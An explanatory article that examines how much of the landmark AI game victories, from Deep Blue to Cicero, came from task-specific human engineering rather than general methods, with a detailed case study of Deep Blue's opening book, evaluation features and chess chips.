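# How much of landmark AI victories came from task-specific human engineering

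## What counts as task-specific human engineering?

Between 1997 and 2022, computer programs beat or matched strong human players at chess, the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Go, poker, the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, and the board game Diplomacy. Newspapers, and often researchers, treated each win as a measure of progress in artificial intelligence. All of these programs combined general methods, which people can apply to a new task with little or no new work, and task-specific engineering, which is human work that helps a program at one task and that people must redo for the next. How much forecasters can infer about other tasks from a win at one game depends heavily on the proportions of the two.

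*Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin et al., 2018) illustrates the difference with AlphaGo, a Go program that received hand-made descriptions of the board, such as which stones a player could capture. These descriptions require no extra work when the program plays another match of Go, but they do when somebody wants to adapt it to a different game.

### The landmark systems

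Eight systems account for most of the headlines.

| System and maker | Year | Task | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (IBM) | 1997 | Chess | Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion | Won 3½–2½ |
| Watson (IBM) | 2011 | *Jeopardy!* | Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's greatest champions | $77,147 against $24,000 and $21,600 |
| AlphaGo (DeepMind) | 2016 | Go | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | Won 4–1 |
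| Libratus (Carnegie Mellon University) | 2017 | Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker | Four professionals | Won over 120,000 hands |
| Pluribus (Carnegie Mellon and Facebook) | 2019 | Six-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker | Professionals, five at a time | Won over 10,000 hands |
| AlphaStar (DeepMind) | 2019 | StarCraft II | The professionals TLO and MaNa, later ranked online players | Beat both behind closed doors, lost a live game to MaNa, later reached the top league |
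| OpenAI Five (OpenAI) | 2019 | Dota 2, with a reduced set of characters | OG, the world champion team | Won 2–0 |
| Cicero (Meta) | 2022 | Diplomacy | People in an anonymous online league | Top 10% of those who played more than one game |

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a review of how researchers and the press described such contests, gives the scores for Deep Blue and AlphaGo and the outcome of AlphaStar's early matches. PBS (2011) reported the Watson totals.

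The results in the last column rest on very different amounts of evidence. Playing strength is usually measured by Elo rating, which predicts the score between two players from the gap in their ratings. A 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%, and a 230-point lead about 79%. Deep Blue's 3½–2½ win would correspond to a lead of roughly 60 points, but six games are far too few to establish a gap that small. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) raised the same concern about Watson's *Jeopardy!* contest before it took place. One or two games depend partly on luck and betting, so the team measured Watson's question answering separately. The poker results rest on thousands of hands because luck decides so many individual hands.

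### Why a win leaves the question open

It is reasonable to infer that a person who plays chess at a high level is clever in other ways too. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains that nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used a general ability to learn it. The inference fails for a machine, because its designers may have done the learning. Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill at a known task by building in prior knowledge or supplying more training data, and that neither necessarily improves the system's ability to handle anything new.

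The second of these is easy to overlook because a program that learns from data looks more general than one that follows hand-written rules. Chollet's example is a large lookup table that stores situations with a good action for each and responds to a new situation by finding the nearest stored one. Given unlimited data, such a table could play any video game well. Although it would have learned everything from experience, it would be useless at the next game until someone filled it with data from that game.

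Chollet's conclusion that beating people at a game with unlimited knowledge or data brings the field no closer to general AI goes further than his argument supports. Canaan and colleagues observe that once a program reaches a benchmark, researchers often go on to make it less dependent on human expertise and easier to apply to similar problems. For example, by the end of 2017 DeepMind had built a successor to AlphaGo that used no human games, and then AlphaZero, which used the same basic design to learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well. A win that took a lot of task-specific work may therefore contain a method that works on other problems, or it may not, and you can't tell which from the score.

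### How the systems choose and learn

Most of the board-game and poker programs rely on search, which means looking ahead through possible moves and replies. For example, a chess program checks whether a capture would lose its queen two moves later. Searching every line to the end is impossible in practice. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, estimates that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and lasts about 80 moves, while Go has about 250 and lasts about 150. This gives more than 10^123 possible sequences for chess and nearly 10^360 for Go.

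So a program has to prune. It can skip moves that look unpromising. It can also stop searching after a while and estimate who is ahead. This takes an evaluation function, which is a rule or network that scores a position without searching further. The simplest one for chess adds up the values of the pieces, with nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. Better ones also use features, which are properties of the position that a person has programmed it to detect, such as a rook on an open file (a column with no pawns).

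Programmers can write all this by hand or have the program learn it. In imitation learning, a system learns to copy recorded human actions. AlphaGo's first network, for example, trained on 30 million positions from an internet Go server to predict the move the human player chose. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. AlphaGo's second network started as a copy of the first and then played games, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely.

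In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, a system plays against a copy of itself, so it needs no human partner. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo that used no human games, played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. This takes a lot of compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. Systems also differ greatly in how much compute they use during play. The largest 2016 version of AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, whereas AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips. Compute is not human engineering, but it can replace some of it, as when AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of its own games instead of human game records.

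### Six kinds of human input

People put at least six kinds of work into these systems, and a system with little of one kind may have a lot of another.

**Knowledge** is what people know about the task and write into the program. The classic example is Deep Blue's evaluation function, which drew on the judgement of chess experts. Knowledge also includes the rules of a game. DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero as "given no domain knowledge except the game rules". Marcus replies in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the exception matters, because a person can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, whereas AlphaZero depended on programmers to supply them.

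**Data** carries human skill into a system without anyone having to spell it out. AlphaGo learned to copy human moves from 30 million positions. Those moves reflect many judgements about what is sensible, and no engineer at DeepMind had to write any of them down. Choosing the data is also work, since somebody has to decide whose games are worth copying.

The **objective** is what the system's training rewards. AlphaGo received no reward until the game ended. A Dota 2 match can last most of an hour and involve thousands of small decisions, so a reward based only on the final result gives a system very little feedback to learn from. OpenAI therefore also rewarded its system for intermediate gains such as gold and kills. This is called reward shaping, and the rewards reflect people's opinions about what good play looks like.

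**Structure** means the parts of a program that designers fit to the game, above all the search or planning procedure. Marcus points out that DeepMind's programmers built tree search into AlphaGo and its successors, rather than having the programs learn it from data. DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had no search. Marcus's explanation is that short-term tactics were mostly enough for those games, while Go and chess require some way of sorting through a great many alternatives.

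**Interface** covers what a system sees, how fast it may act and which parts of the game are left out. A human Dota player has to click on a unit to read its exact attributes. OpenAI Five received the health and attack value of every visible unit at once, as numbers, although OpenAI also imposed a reaction delay of about 200 milliseconds. IBM and the producers of *Jeopardy!* agreed to exclude clues with pictures or sound, and clues that the host has to explain aloud. Unlike other task-specific engineering, interface work changes the task and not the player, so a result can look better without any gain in ability.

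The last kind is the **software around a model**, also called a harness or scaffold. It matters most for systems that contain a language model, a network trained to predict text. Such a model only produces text, so to play chess it needs another program to show it the position and carry out its move. That program might also list the legal moves, keep notes on earlier games or let the model try again after a mistake. Cicero is the only landmark system in the table with a language model at its centre, and its designers added filters that removed nonsensical messages before other players could see them.

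Marcus offers a more compact scheme, in which a system's abilities depend on its built-in algorithms, representations and knowledge, and on its experience. This covers knowledge, data and structure well. It has no obvious place for dropping a rule of the game or allowing a retry after an illegal move, because Marcus was asking what a learner starts with, and these are conditions under which it performs.

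### A difference of degree

Human inputs of the same kind can differ in how task-specific they are. AlphaGo Zero's built-in structure, for example, included some parts that apply widely and others that apply to few tasks. Convolution, a network design that lets a system recognise the same pattern wherever it appears, works on photographs as well as on Go boards. The program's use of symmetry is much more specific. A Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or mirrored, and AlphaGo Zero's designers built that fact into the program. A chess position does not, so they left this feature out of AlphaZero, which also played chess.

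Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo and its successors used to look ahead, falls somewhere between general methods and task-specific engineering. It builds a tree of possible continuations by simulation, concentrating on the promising ones. It is general in the sense that the same procedure was used for Go, chess and shogi, but it requires a simulator that can work out exactly what position follows from a move. The rules of a board game provide one. In poker, however, the opponent's cards are hidden, and in a negotiation no rules determine how the other side will respond. Marcus estimated that AlphaZero's machinery would probably suffice for two-player games with no chance or hidden information, and would become less effective the further one moved from them. DeepMind later loosened the simulator requirement with MuZero, which learned its own model of the game to use in the search, so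 the method now applies more widely than it did when Marcus made his estimate.

A training method and the system it produces can also differ in how general they are. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with a general architecture for learning games but notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Both descriptions are right. The method's generality matters when estimating how much work the next board game will take, while the network's generality determines what the finished chess program can do besides chess.

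How inputs are classified is also partly a matter of convention, and human game records show how much the choice can matter. Chollet would count them as training data. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues count them as human knowledge, so they could put "without Human Knowledge" in the title of a paper about a program that had the rules of Go and a tree search built in. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues put learning from human players under a third heading, "manipulation", by which they mean human effort in general, and they measure it by the Elo rating of the players the system learned from. They accept that such boundaries are fuzzy but think this does no harm as long as every resource is counted somewhere. Marcus's dispute with DeepMind over whether AlphaGo Zero started from a blank slate is also largely about classification, since the two sides agree on what the programmers built in but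 disagree on how much of it to call knowledge.

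## How can the contribution of task-specific work be measured?

Researchers who agree on what went into a system may still disagree about how much each input mattered. Three kinds of experiment can narrow the disagreement. In an ablation, researchers remove one part of the system and measure how much performance falls. In a transfer test, they move the system to a new task and record how well it performs and how much human work the move took. In a replacement by compute, they remove the human input and estimate how much more compute the system needs to regain its original performance. These experiments can give quite different answers for the same system.

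### Removing a part

Ablation is usually the easiest of these to run, since developers need only their own system and a way to measure its strength. But the results are easy to misread, because the losses from removing components one at a time need not sum to the loss from removing them all together.

Consider an invented chess program that gets its strength from hand-written features and from search. Its Elo rating depends on which of them it has:

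| Version of the invented program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Features only | 200 |
| Search only | 300 |
| Both | 900 |

Removing the features from the full program lowers its strength by 600 points, and removing the search lowers it by 700. These losses add up to 1,300 points, more than the program's total of 900. As shares of the program's strength, they would be 67% for the features and 78% for search. Adding each component to the bare program gives a total that is too small. Features alone add 200 points and search alone adds 300, so the other 400 come from combining them. An interaction like this is plausible in chess, because a deep search is only as good as its evaluation of the positions it reaches, and good evaluation is of limited use to a program that can't look far enough ahead to see the next capture.

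The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each part's contribution over every possible order of adding the parts. Features add 200 points if they come first and 600 if they come after search, an average of 400. Search adds 300 if it comes first and 700 if it comes after features, an average of 500. The two averages sum to 900, the total gain from both parts.

With two parts, this amounts to splitting the 400-point bonus equally. The equal split is a convention, because the four ratings don't show that the features account for half of the bonus rather than a quarter. If a team already had a strong search and then hired a grandmaster to help write the features, it could truthfully say that the grandmaster's work added 600 points. That is also the right number for somebody who wants to know how the program would have done without the grandmaster.

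Shapley values also require a measurement for every combination of parts, which means 4 versions of the system for two parts, 32 for five and more than a million for twenty. Few teams could do this for a system that takes weeks to train. It is more practical for harnesses, whose components can be switched off without retraining. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning instructions, tools, memory, a format for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt to reflect on each step. On questions that required combining several facts, tools accounted for 70% of the total Shapley value, with negative values counted as positive. Planning had a negative value, so on average it made the system worse.

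Liu also found that a statistical model with one fixed number per component explained about 92% of the variation among the 32 combinations, so simple ablations would have come fairly close in this case. But the numbers did not hold for a different language model. On a scale from 0 to 1, adding reflection to tools lowered the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 0.284 to 0.212 and raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter model from 0.369 to 0.441. Each figure comes from one run of 100 questions. When Liu repeated the test ten times on the smaller model, the average loss from reflection was 0.04, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

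Some evidence suggests that Shapley values track how well a component does its job. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) compares the Shapley values for planning, reasoning and action on algebra problems with grades that another language model gave to the same abilities. The correlations were 0.81, 0.77 and 0.67, respectively.

Parts can also overlap, in which case their combined contribution is smaller than their separate contributions suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute various improvements saved in training small language models. The starting point was an LSTM, a type of network that was standard before the transformer, which today's language models use. Multiplying the separate savings gave a predicted 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but the measured reduction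 with all the improvements together was 7.9-fold.

Overlap between components is a particular problem when measuring the contribution of human work. For example, a chess program with an opening book might also search deeply enough to find most of the book's moves itself. Removing the book would then barely weaken the program, and an observer might conclude that compiling it was a waste of time, even though the program may have relied on the book for years when its search was weaker.

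Measuring a part's value by removing it has two further problems. First, developers tune the rest of a system around each part, so removing one without retraining exaggerates its value. Careful ablations, such as those of the Go program KataGo, therefore train a separate version without the part. Second, much human work leaves no part to remove, as when an engineer contributes knowledge about the task by trying twelve network designs and keeping the best.

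Ablation also measures only how much a part matters, not whether it is specific to the task. In the hypothetical program, search gets more credit than features, but a programmer could reuse the search for shogi and would have to write new features.

### Moving to another task

To see how much of a system is reusable, researchers have to try reusing it. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary reproducibility, which means getting the same result again from the same code and data. They use "general replicability" for whether a technique works on other problems once the accounts include the effort of adapting it. Their formula for the total cost over n tasks is

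C + C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

where C is the system cost, which the developers pay once, and each of the other terms is the application cost of one task. Their example is speech recognition. Early systems needed hours of extra customisation for every user, so they had a high application cost, while more recent ones work for a new user without it.

Development work and the work added for each task need to be measured separately. For example, a hypothetical purpose-built system might take 2 person-years to design and 10 more for each task, while a general method might take 40 to develop and 1 for each task.

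| Number of tasks | Purpose-built system | General method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 41 |
| 4 | 42 | 44 |
| 5 | 52 | 45 |
| 20 | 202 | 60 |

The general method takes less total work from the fifth task on. As the number of tasks grows, the average work per task approaches the work needed to apply the method to one more task, which is 10 person-years for the task-specific method and 1 for the general one. A team that wants a single public victory has good reason to choose the method that takes 12 person-years over the one that takes 41, so it would be unsurprising if one-off contests led to a lot of task-specific engineering. That team's win would be poor evidence that the next task will take little work.

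Most of the numbers to put into the formula are missing. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues examined five systems that DeepMind described in three papers, which were the versions of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, the stronger AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. They judged that the papers only partly reported the Go knowledge each system used. They also found that papers on Atari games regularly reported data, compute and performance but not much else.

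They therefore left knowledge out of their comparison of the five systems and plotted playing strength, compute, and the strength of the human players each system learned from. They then looked for the Pareto frontier, the set of systems for which no other system does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero were on the frontier, but AlphaGo Fan was not, because AlphaGo Zero played better with less compute and no human games.

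AlphaZero was not on the frontier, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call it a breakthrough because it solved several tasks, while the AlphaGo versions solved only one. This is sensible, but it depends on the application cost, which their chart left out. In terms of their formula, they are claiming that AlphaZero had a lower application cost for chess and shogi than AlphaGo would have had, and nobody published figures that would show how much lower.

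Even with full records, the result of a transfer test depends heavily on the choice of new task. Shogi resembles chess in having a board, exact rules and no hidden information, so success at both shows less than success at chess and poker would. A weak result may also reflect a lack of time, if a team spent four years on the original task and only two months on the new one. IBM's trial of Watson on a different set of questions before the *Jeopardy!* match raises this issue. A strong result can mislead too, because engineers who learned from the first task will adapt the system faster than a new team could.

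### Replacing human work with compute

Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, suggests counting human input directly. Other things equal, a result shows more progress if the system needed less human work to reach it. Brundage's example is DQN, DeepMind's Atari program, which learned many games without anyone adjusting its settings for each game or telling it which things on the screen mattered. Brundage would also consider the expertise required, so that a performance a non-expert can get from a system represents more progress than the same performance from a system that a graduate student has to set up.

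Two versions of a system rarely differ only in their task-specific work. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but DeepMind also changed the network and the training method, and the program needed a great deal of self-play. Weighing the human work saved against the extra computation requires some way to convert one into the other.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated such a rate for techniques that people add to a language model after its main training. They call it the compute-equivalent gain and define it in four steps:

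1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and measure its performance.
2. Add the technique and measure the improved performance.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the improved performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In one case, a language model wrote 100 answers to each maths problem and a second model, trained to spot correct solutions, picked one. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters did better than a model with 175 billion parameters that didn't use it. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the method improved performance by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. However, it also made the smaller model use about 200 times as much compute to run.

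A figure like this measures how much human work helps on a task, not how much work was done. Another technique in the same survey gave a gain of about 8 by training the checking model on 800,000 human judgements of individual reasoning steps. The extra training took about 0.001% of the original compute. Even at five seconds each, the judgements would have taken about 1,100 hours, which the calculation leaves out. Davidson and colleagues also warn that many such techniques help in only one domain, whereas extra training compute tends to help in many. A technique with a gain of 20 on arithmetic is therefore worth much less than 20 times the compute.

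The amount of compute needed to replace task-specific work also depends heavily on how quickly strength rises with compute. Suppose the invented chess program gains 100 Elo points from each doubling of compute. It would need six doublings, or 64 times the compute, to regain the 600 points it lost when its features were removed. If each doubling added only 50 points, it would need twelve doublings, or 4,096 times the compute.

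Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would match the gains from two techniques used with Minerva, a Google language model. The techniques were further training on scientific and mathematical text, and answering each question many times and submitting the most common answer. They estimated that the two together improved performance as much as about 6 times the training compute would on fairly easy maths problems, and 1.2 million times on a harder set. They regard some of these figures as implausibly high, and suggest that their assumption about how performance rises with compute was wrong. A huge figure may also mean only that extra compute hardly helps on that test. The ratio is meaningless when no amount of extra training could match the technique. For example, more training would not let a language model without tools open a web page.

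The result also depends on the scale and on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute developers used in 2017 gave a factor of about 77. They also showed that a series of systems can seem to improve exponentially against one reference method and not at all against another.

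Despite these problems, replacement by compute is useful for forecasting because it converts human work into years of compute growth. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the invented program's developers would wait about three years for 64 times the compute and about six years for 4,096 times. So even a rough estimate can help show whether a piece of human engineering brought a result forward by a few years or by decades.

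### Chollet's definition

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* counts both a system's data and what people built into it against its score. It defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Priors are what the system has before it starts to learn, including knowledge its designers wrote in. Experience is the data or practice it receives. Generalization difficulty is how much the test differs from what the system encountered in training. Roughly, the formula takes the skill a system reaches on each task, weights it by generalization difficulty, divides by priors plus experience, and averages over the tasks.

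AlphaGo Zero shows how much Chollet's formula differs from counting human work alone. It is clear progress by Brundage's standard, because it did not learn from human games. Chollet's formula would count all 4.9 million games of self-play against it. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), notes that two definitions can both use the term "human-level" and still give different results when tested if one measures task output and the other learning efficiency. AlphaGo Zero was far above human level at Go in task output and well below it in learning efficiency. ARC Prize, the organisation behind a benchmark that Chollet designed, defines AGI as a system that can "match the learning efficiency of humans".

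The formula is hard to defend. Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence* that it measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which depends on the programming language. Generalization difficulty is a ratio of two such lengths. If they are 1 and 100 in one language, the ratio is 1/100. If both programs are a million units longer in another language, the ratio is almost exactly 1. Choosing one language with very little built into it would remove the ambiguity, but no algorithm can compute these shortest lengths in general, or even approximate them to within a fixed error. Gurevich does not think this matters much for Chollet's main idea, which does not need the formula. But it means nobody can calculate a score for AlphaGo Zero and compare it with Deep Blue's.

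Other objections are to the idea itself. Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist whom Gurevich consulted, asks what real-world phenomenon the model is supposed to correspond to. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that Chollet's definition departs too far from the ordinary meaning of the word, because children learn faster than adults in many ways and would count as more intelligent. Chen adds that AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of data points quickly and would far outrank people. This second point is weak because it measures efficiency by time, while Chollet's formula measures it by the amount of data. The point about children is harder to answer if the definition is supposed to capture the ordinary meaning of intelligence, but it has less force if the definition is used only to separate learning from engineering.

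Chen's strongest objection concerns learning curves. One student may learn quickly at first and slow down at 90% of the material, while another starts slowly and then overtakes. Which of them learns more efficiently depends on the level of skill at which they are compared. Chollet's formula settles this with a skill threshold for each task, but someone has to choose the threshold. For games this choice could decide the comparison, because a method that reaches amateur strength quickly may not be the one that reaches championship strength with the least practice. Chen also objects that Chollet takes human intelligence as the standard, which makes the definition easier to apply but human-centred.

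Chollet's approach tries to hold priors and experience fixed rather than measure them. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) gives the test-taker a few examples of each puzzle, and the puzzles are meant to require only knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early, such as the idea of an object or of number. This works only while developers cannot prepare for the puzzles. If they write software for that kind of puzzle, or train on thousands of similar ones, they bring the engineering and the data back in. A new benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3 faces the same risk. In the landmark contests, every team knew which game it had to win and could spend years preparing for it.

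## How much of Deep Blue's chess was put in by hand?

Deep Blue is the earliest of the landmark systems and looks like the clearest case of task-specific engineering. *Deep Blue* (2002), by Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built the machine at IBM, describes how it worked. Engineers and grandmasters (holders of the highest chess title) supplied most of its chess knowledge by hand, and Hsu designed chips that could only play chess. But the machine also depended on search methods that work for many games, and the team never measured how much each part added.

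### From the opening book to the chess chips

To choose a move, Deep Blue first looked for the position in its opening book, a list of prepared moves for the start of the game. If it found the position, it played the stored move without calculating. The book covered only about 4,000 positions. Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster, compiled most of it with help from three other grandmasters, and they favoured openings that led to positions the machine played well.

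If a position was not in its opening book, Deep Blue used its extended book, which IBM's software had built from a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. For several million opening positions, the software scored each move that grandmasters had played. A move scored higher if strong players had chosen it often, recently and successfully, or if commentators had praised it. Deep Blue then gave the move a bonus of up to half a pawn in its search, which favoured established moves but still allowed it to choose others. If the bonus was unusually large, Deep Blue played the move immediately.

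The extended book still relied on human skill, but nobody at IBM had to judge the individual moves. The team introduced it in 1991 because a good opening book takes a lot of time and expertise to build, and they had other priorities. In the second game of the 1996 match against Garry Kasparov, which Kasparov won, a configuration error left Deep Blue without its hand-made book. With the extended book, Deep Blue stayed within known theory until move 13 and reached a respectable position. That is only one game, but it suggests that the hand-made book was one of the easier parts to replace.

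In the second game of the 1997 match, the sequence worked as intended. Deep Blue's first nine moves came from the opening book, and the next eight were automatic moves from the extended book. On moves 18 and 19, the extended book contributed only small bonuses of 0.17 and 0.09 of a pawn. Kasparov's 19th move led to a position outside the database, and from there the machine relied on search alone.

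Chess programmers measure search depth in plies, each of which is one move by one player. Hsu (1999) describes how Deep Blue divided a 12-ply search. One of its 30 computers, the master node, searched the first four plies, which produced about a thousand positions. All 30 nodes then searched those positions four plies further, which produced about a million. They passed these to 480 chess chips, 16 per node, for the last four plies. The software on the nodes handled less than 1% of the positions but controlled about two-thirds of the depth. It could also follow forcing lines, such as a series of checks, to about 40 plies.

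The basic search algorithm, alpha-beta pruning, was decades old and not specific to chess. It stops examining a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. Deep Blue searched close to 40 billion positions per move, and Hsu calculates that at this scale pruning speeds up the search by as much as 40 billion times, provided the program tries the best moves first. Another old technique, quiescence search, continues past the normal depth until pending captures are resolved. In an early experiment, a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper. Searching four extra plies can require a thousand times as many positions, while quiescence search requires only two to four times as many.

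Deep Blue's chips were designed specifically for chess. Their move generator was an 8-by-8 grid of circuits, one for each square, wired together according to how the pieces move. Hsu thought the skills behind Deep Blue could be applied to shogi, but the circuits could not have been. Deep Blue's computing power is therefore hard to separate from task-specific engineering, because most of it came from hardware that was useless for any other task.

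### Eight thousand features

At the end of each line of search, a chip scored the position. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu report that the evaluation function had about 8,000 features, up from about 6,400 in 1996, and that they created and tuned most of them by hand. Many of these features are table entries that each give the value of one variant of the same idea, so the function contained fewer than 8,000 separate ideas about chess.

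One example is the table for rooks on files. A simple program might give a fixed bonus to any rook on an open file. Deep Blue's table distinguished five properties of the rook's situation, which had 2, 4, 2, 3 and 4 possible values, so it had 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 entries, one for each combination. The chip identified the combination that applied, read its entry from a small memory and added it to the position's score.

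Suppose, with invented numbers, that one entry is worth 0.30 of a pawn and another 0.05. If two lines of play end in positions that differ only in this respect, the first scores a quarter of a pawn higher and the search chooses it. If the second line also wins a pawn, the search chooses that line instead. A hand-set entry therefore influenced the choice of move, but its effect depended on thousands of other values.

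A pawn normally blocks a rook, but Deep Blue's evaluation function treated some pawns as half-transparent and gave a rook behind one part of the credit for an open file. The partial credit makes sense when the player can exchange the pawn and open the file later. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu call the rule critical in game 2 of the 1997 match, in which Deep Blue placed its rooks on the a-file before opening it.

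The idea of giving a rook credit before its file opens seems to have come from Benjamin's work as a tester. According to a New York Times report, *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), Benjamin noticed that the machine tended to exchange pawns too early when this would open a file for a rook. It needed to count the rook's advantage in advance so that it would not rush the exchange. Benjamin had joined the team full-time in August 1996 and spent the months before the match playing through positions, looking for weaknesses and filling notebooks with observations, which Hoane then turned into code.

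Hsu designed the chip so that this process could continue after it was built. In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, he wrote that the aim was to include every evaluation term from the chess books, plus terms for every known weakness of computers. Software could adjust the weight of each positional feature separately, and the team changed weights between games in 1997. Hsu wanted adjustable weights because strong humans learn an opponent's weaknesses during a match. In 1984 the chess master David Levy beat Cray Blitz, a program of comparable strength, 4–0 by exploiting its weaknesses. In 1996 Kasparov was level with Deep Blue after four games and then won the last two easily.

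Automated methods played a smaller part. The team used software tools to look for poorly chosen weights, and with one of them found that some hand-set values were too low. Hand tuning had therefore left the program weaker than it could have been, although the team still relied on it for most of the evaluation function. They also tried to adapt Flash, a program for finding similarities between genetic sequences, to recognise positions resembling those in earlier grandmaster games. This failed because a difference on a single square can completely change a position.

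### What won the match?

Nobody published a full ablation of Deep Blue. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu conclude that its search capacity, selective extension of important lines and complex evaluation function were all critical, but do not report how much weaker it would have been without each one. An ablation would have taken hundreds of games and several versions of the system, and the 1997 machine played only the six games against Kasparov.

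After losing in 1996, the Deep Blue team more than doubled the number of chips, but they judged the search to be good enough and spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation function. Hsu writes that further software work could have made the system two to four times faster, and that they chose to work on chess knowledge instead. This is good evidence that they thought the machine's knowledge was holding it back. It doesn't show that knowledge accounted for most of the machine's strength, because a system that can already search 100 million positions a second may gain more from extra knowledge than from extra speed and still owe most of its strength to speed.

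A hardware bug led to the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. In early 1997 it slowed a single chip to 7–14% of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial chess program on an ordinary PC. The chip played ten games against two leading commercial programs and won them all. Over 40 games, some played with a multi-chip system, Hsu's chips scored 95%, which corresponds to a lead of 300 to 500 rating points.

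The slowed chip had no speed advantage, so the most obvious explanation for its ten wins is its richer evaluation, although the programs may also have differed in how they searched. Hsu warns that the rating lead is a poor measure of real playing strength, because his system kept exploiting the same positional weaknesses in the commercial programs. The effect of the hand-written knowledge is also hard to separate from that of the hardware. Hsu estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for one position, so a PC program with the same evaluation function would have been much slower.

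Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, and his team had Fritz, a commercial program with about a thousandth of Deep Blue's power, analyse the match. Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue 80% of the time within a minute or so, and matched most of the rest after six to eight hours. It failed to find about 1% of the moves, even with substantial hints. Friedel concluded that the difference was in the programming, not the speed.

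The figures can also support the opposite conclusion. Given eight hours for a move, 160 times the three minutes Deep Blue normally had, a program with a less elaborate evaluation function found nearly all of Deep Blue's moves. But the proportion of matching moves is a poor measure of strength, because most moves are fairly routine and one or two can decide a game, and 1% of the moves in a match of this length is two or three moves.

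Kasparov thought only the world's best players could have found Deep Blue's 37th move in game 2, bishop to e4, and he suspected that a human had intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, explain the move mainly by search. The machine spent about 15 minutes on it, found that its original choice would win material but give Kasparov compensation, and switched to the bishop move, which kept the gain without giving him compensation. When Wolff Morrow, a chess fan, tried the position on ordinary PC programs ten years later, they all found the move instantly.

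Not all of the same programs chose the 26th move, pawn to f4. Fritz 10, which chose nearly all of Deep Blue's other moves in the game, picked a different one. Replying to Morrow, Benjamin (2007) wrote that the move resulted from his laboratory work. He had repeatedly forced the machine to play closed positions, in which pawns block most of the board, and tried to get it to use "levers", pawn moves that challenge the opponent's pawns. He added that the team may have set the value for levers unusually high to make sure the machine would play them. Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) treats Deep Blue as a victory for massive search over human knowledge. This move is a good counterexample, but it is only one move.

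The endgame databases, which stored the correct result for positions with only a few pieces left, were not critical to the match. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu also say that the preparation aimed specifically at Kasparov was never used, because he avoided his usual openings. The preparation may still have affected the match, since he chose unusual openings partly to get the machine, and the people preparing it, into unfamiliar positions. He later called this a mistake because it meant playing against his own instincts.

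The match was level at 2½–2½ before the deciding sixth game. Kasparov played a known mistake on his seventh move, and Deep Blue replied by sacrificing a knight for a pawn. Kasparov resigned after 19 moves. Cape Argus (2024) quotes Miguel Illescas, one of the grandmasters who worked on the opening book, as saying that the team had programmed the machine that same morning to play this capture if the position arose. A grandmaster had played the same sacrifice a decade earlier, so the extended book might have suggested it anyway, but the team had put it in by hand. This instruction is part of why Deep Blue won the match, even though it had little to do with how well the machine played chess in general.

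### Stockfish and the end of hand-written evaluation

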